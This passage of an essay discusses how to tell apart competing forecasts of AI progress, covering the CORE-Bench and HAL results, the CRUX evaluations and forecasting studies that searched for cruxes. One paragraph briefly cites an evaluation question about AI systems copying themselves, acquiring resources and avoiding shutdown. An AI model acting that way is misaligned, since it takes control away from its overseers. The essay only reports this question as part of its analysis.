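As of November 2026, the *HAL* team at Princeton University says it has paused adding new models to its leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability. The best results shown for the nine benchmarks all come from models released in 2025, so the leaderboard provides no early warning about newer models.

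One of its last updates also shows how such a system can miss what it is meant to detect. CORE-Bench, a benchmark from the same group, tests whether agents can reproduce the computational results of published papers. The team first ran Claude Opus 4.5 with software of its own. When it switched to Anthropic's Claude Code, the same model did far better, scoring 77.8%, or 95.5% after people corrected the grading by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved. If it had kept the original software and relied on automatic grading, it would have badly underestimated the agent.

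A solved benchmark is close to the kind of threshold that Narayanan and Kapoor said would challenge their claims. If journals still don't routinely have agents reproduce results, the reason should be slow institutions or differences between the benchmark and real papers. The number of journals that use agents this way would be easy to count in each of the next five years, but the announcement didn't predict it, so any number would be compatible with the thesis.

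In April 2026 Kapoor and colleagues launched CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that took over the early-warning role. CRUX gives an agent one long, messy, real task and studies the result in detail. Benchmarks measure average performance, but an early warning needs to show the best that agents can do under favourable conditions, because capabilities that are costly and rare now may soon be cheap. CRUX therefore lets people help the agent past incidental obstacles, such as the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

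The team told Apple about the result of the project's first trial, the iPhone app, four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. This suggests a measurement that neither camp seems to have proposed. If CRUX recorded the date on which an agent first managed each task, and somebody later recorded when agents began doing it widely, the time between the two dates would show how long a capability takes to have an effect, which is what the camps disagree about. Preparing tax returns or running clinical paperwork would be good tasks to measure. Spam would be a poor one, since spammers don't have to wait for a cautious institution to change its procedures.

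CRUX planned a new evaluation every one or two months. By early September, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays included two evaluations, the app trial and the study in which agents tried to answer research questions from unpublished papers. Two in about five months is slower than planned, though the second required over a hundred hours of reading logs.

The project also tries to involve people who disagree. Its 17 founding members have a range of expectations about AI, and Kokotajlo and Cotra took part in conversations that informed it. But the core team works mainly at Princeton with Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026), the two again acknowledge their possible bias and write that in future they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team. Even the existing collaborators interpreted the same logs differently. Some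 thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents got stuck on an early idea and couldn't use criticism.

The August essay comes close to stating another failure condition. If the remaining bottlenecks to fully automated research prove easy to remove, Narayanan and Kapoor write, people should expect dramatic returns to AI progress. But they add that there may be other bottlenecks nobody has recognised because they aren't holding anything up yet. There are good precedents for this, such as the energy supply for data centres, which few people thought about until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on building the centres. The argument is still risky for a view accused of being unfalsifiable, because it can be repeated every time someone removes a bottleneck.

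### The search for cruxes

Other people have tried to find questions whose answers would settle the argument. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor thank the Golden Gate Institute for AI for its efforts to identify cruxes and agree on indicators. Steve Newman, who works there, later joined CRUX and co-wrote both of its studies.

An earlier idea of Newman's, which Cotra described to Narayanan in 2025, shows how hard it is to find a good indicator. Newman proposed tracking the percentage of GitHub issues (bugs and requests that people post) that AI resolves instead of humans. Cotra pointed out that once AI can resolve a certain kind of issue, people will use it for every issue of that kind, leaving open only those it can't handle. The percentage then depends as much on how people divide the work as on how capable the AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same moving frontier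 in jobs, and it means that an indicator based on what people still do may look reassuring however capable AI becomes.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an earlier, more formal attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute on a related question. The institute brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other. Even one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

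The participants were not necessarily being stubborn, because very little that happens by 2030 should change the mind of someone who thinks the danger lies in systems that nobody will build until 2050. Like the camps at CSET, the two groups disagreed largely about timing. They were much closer about the very long run, giving 30% and 40% chances that AI would do humanity severe harm of some kind within a thousand years.

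One of the institute's main questions was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Narayanan would probably learn very little from the answer. He told Cotra that people should assume every model will be capable of escape and self-reproduction, and that safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult. So a question can be a crux for many people who worry about AI and for many sceptics without testing the normal-technology view.

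The signatories ended the joint statement by saying that they were continuing to work together on metrics that would help distinguish in advance between the two futures they envision, and told readers to "stay tuned". As of late November 2026, no joint metrics seem to have appeared.

Neither side's own work in 2026 fills the gap. In January Lifland invited readers of the AI Futures Project to forecast AI's progress that year in benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. These can be measured, but the camps already agree about benchmarks, and uplift is the closest of the four to their dispute.

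Narayanan's new predictions in the July keynote are mostly about work. He expects more professions to split as programming did, with demand for narrow technical skill diverging from demand for people who also decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. He also expects effort to shift from building AI systems to evaluating them, and near-term self-improvement to help mainly with things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and not with creativity. The prediction about self-improvement is the most useful for comparing the two views, because *AI 2027* depends on automated research producing new ideas as well as faster code. But Narayanan also says that nobody clearly knows how to test an AI system's creativity, so the two camps would have to agree on a test before they could use this prediction.
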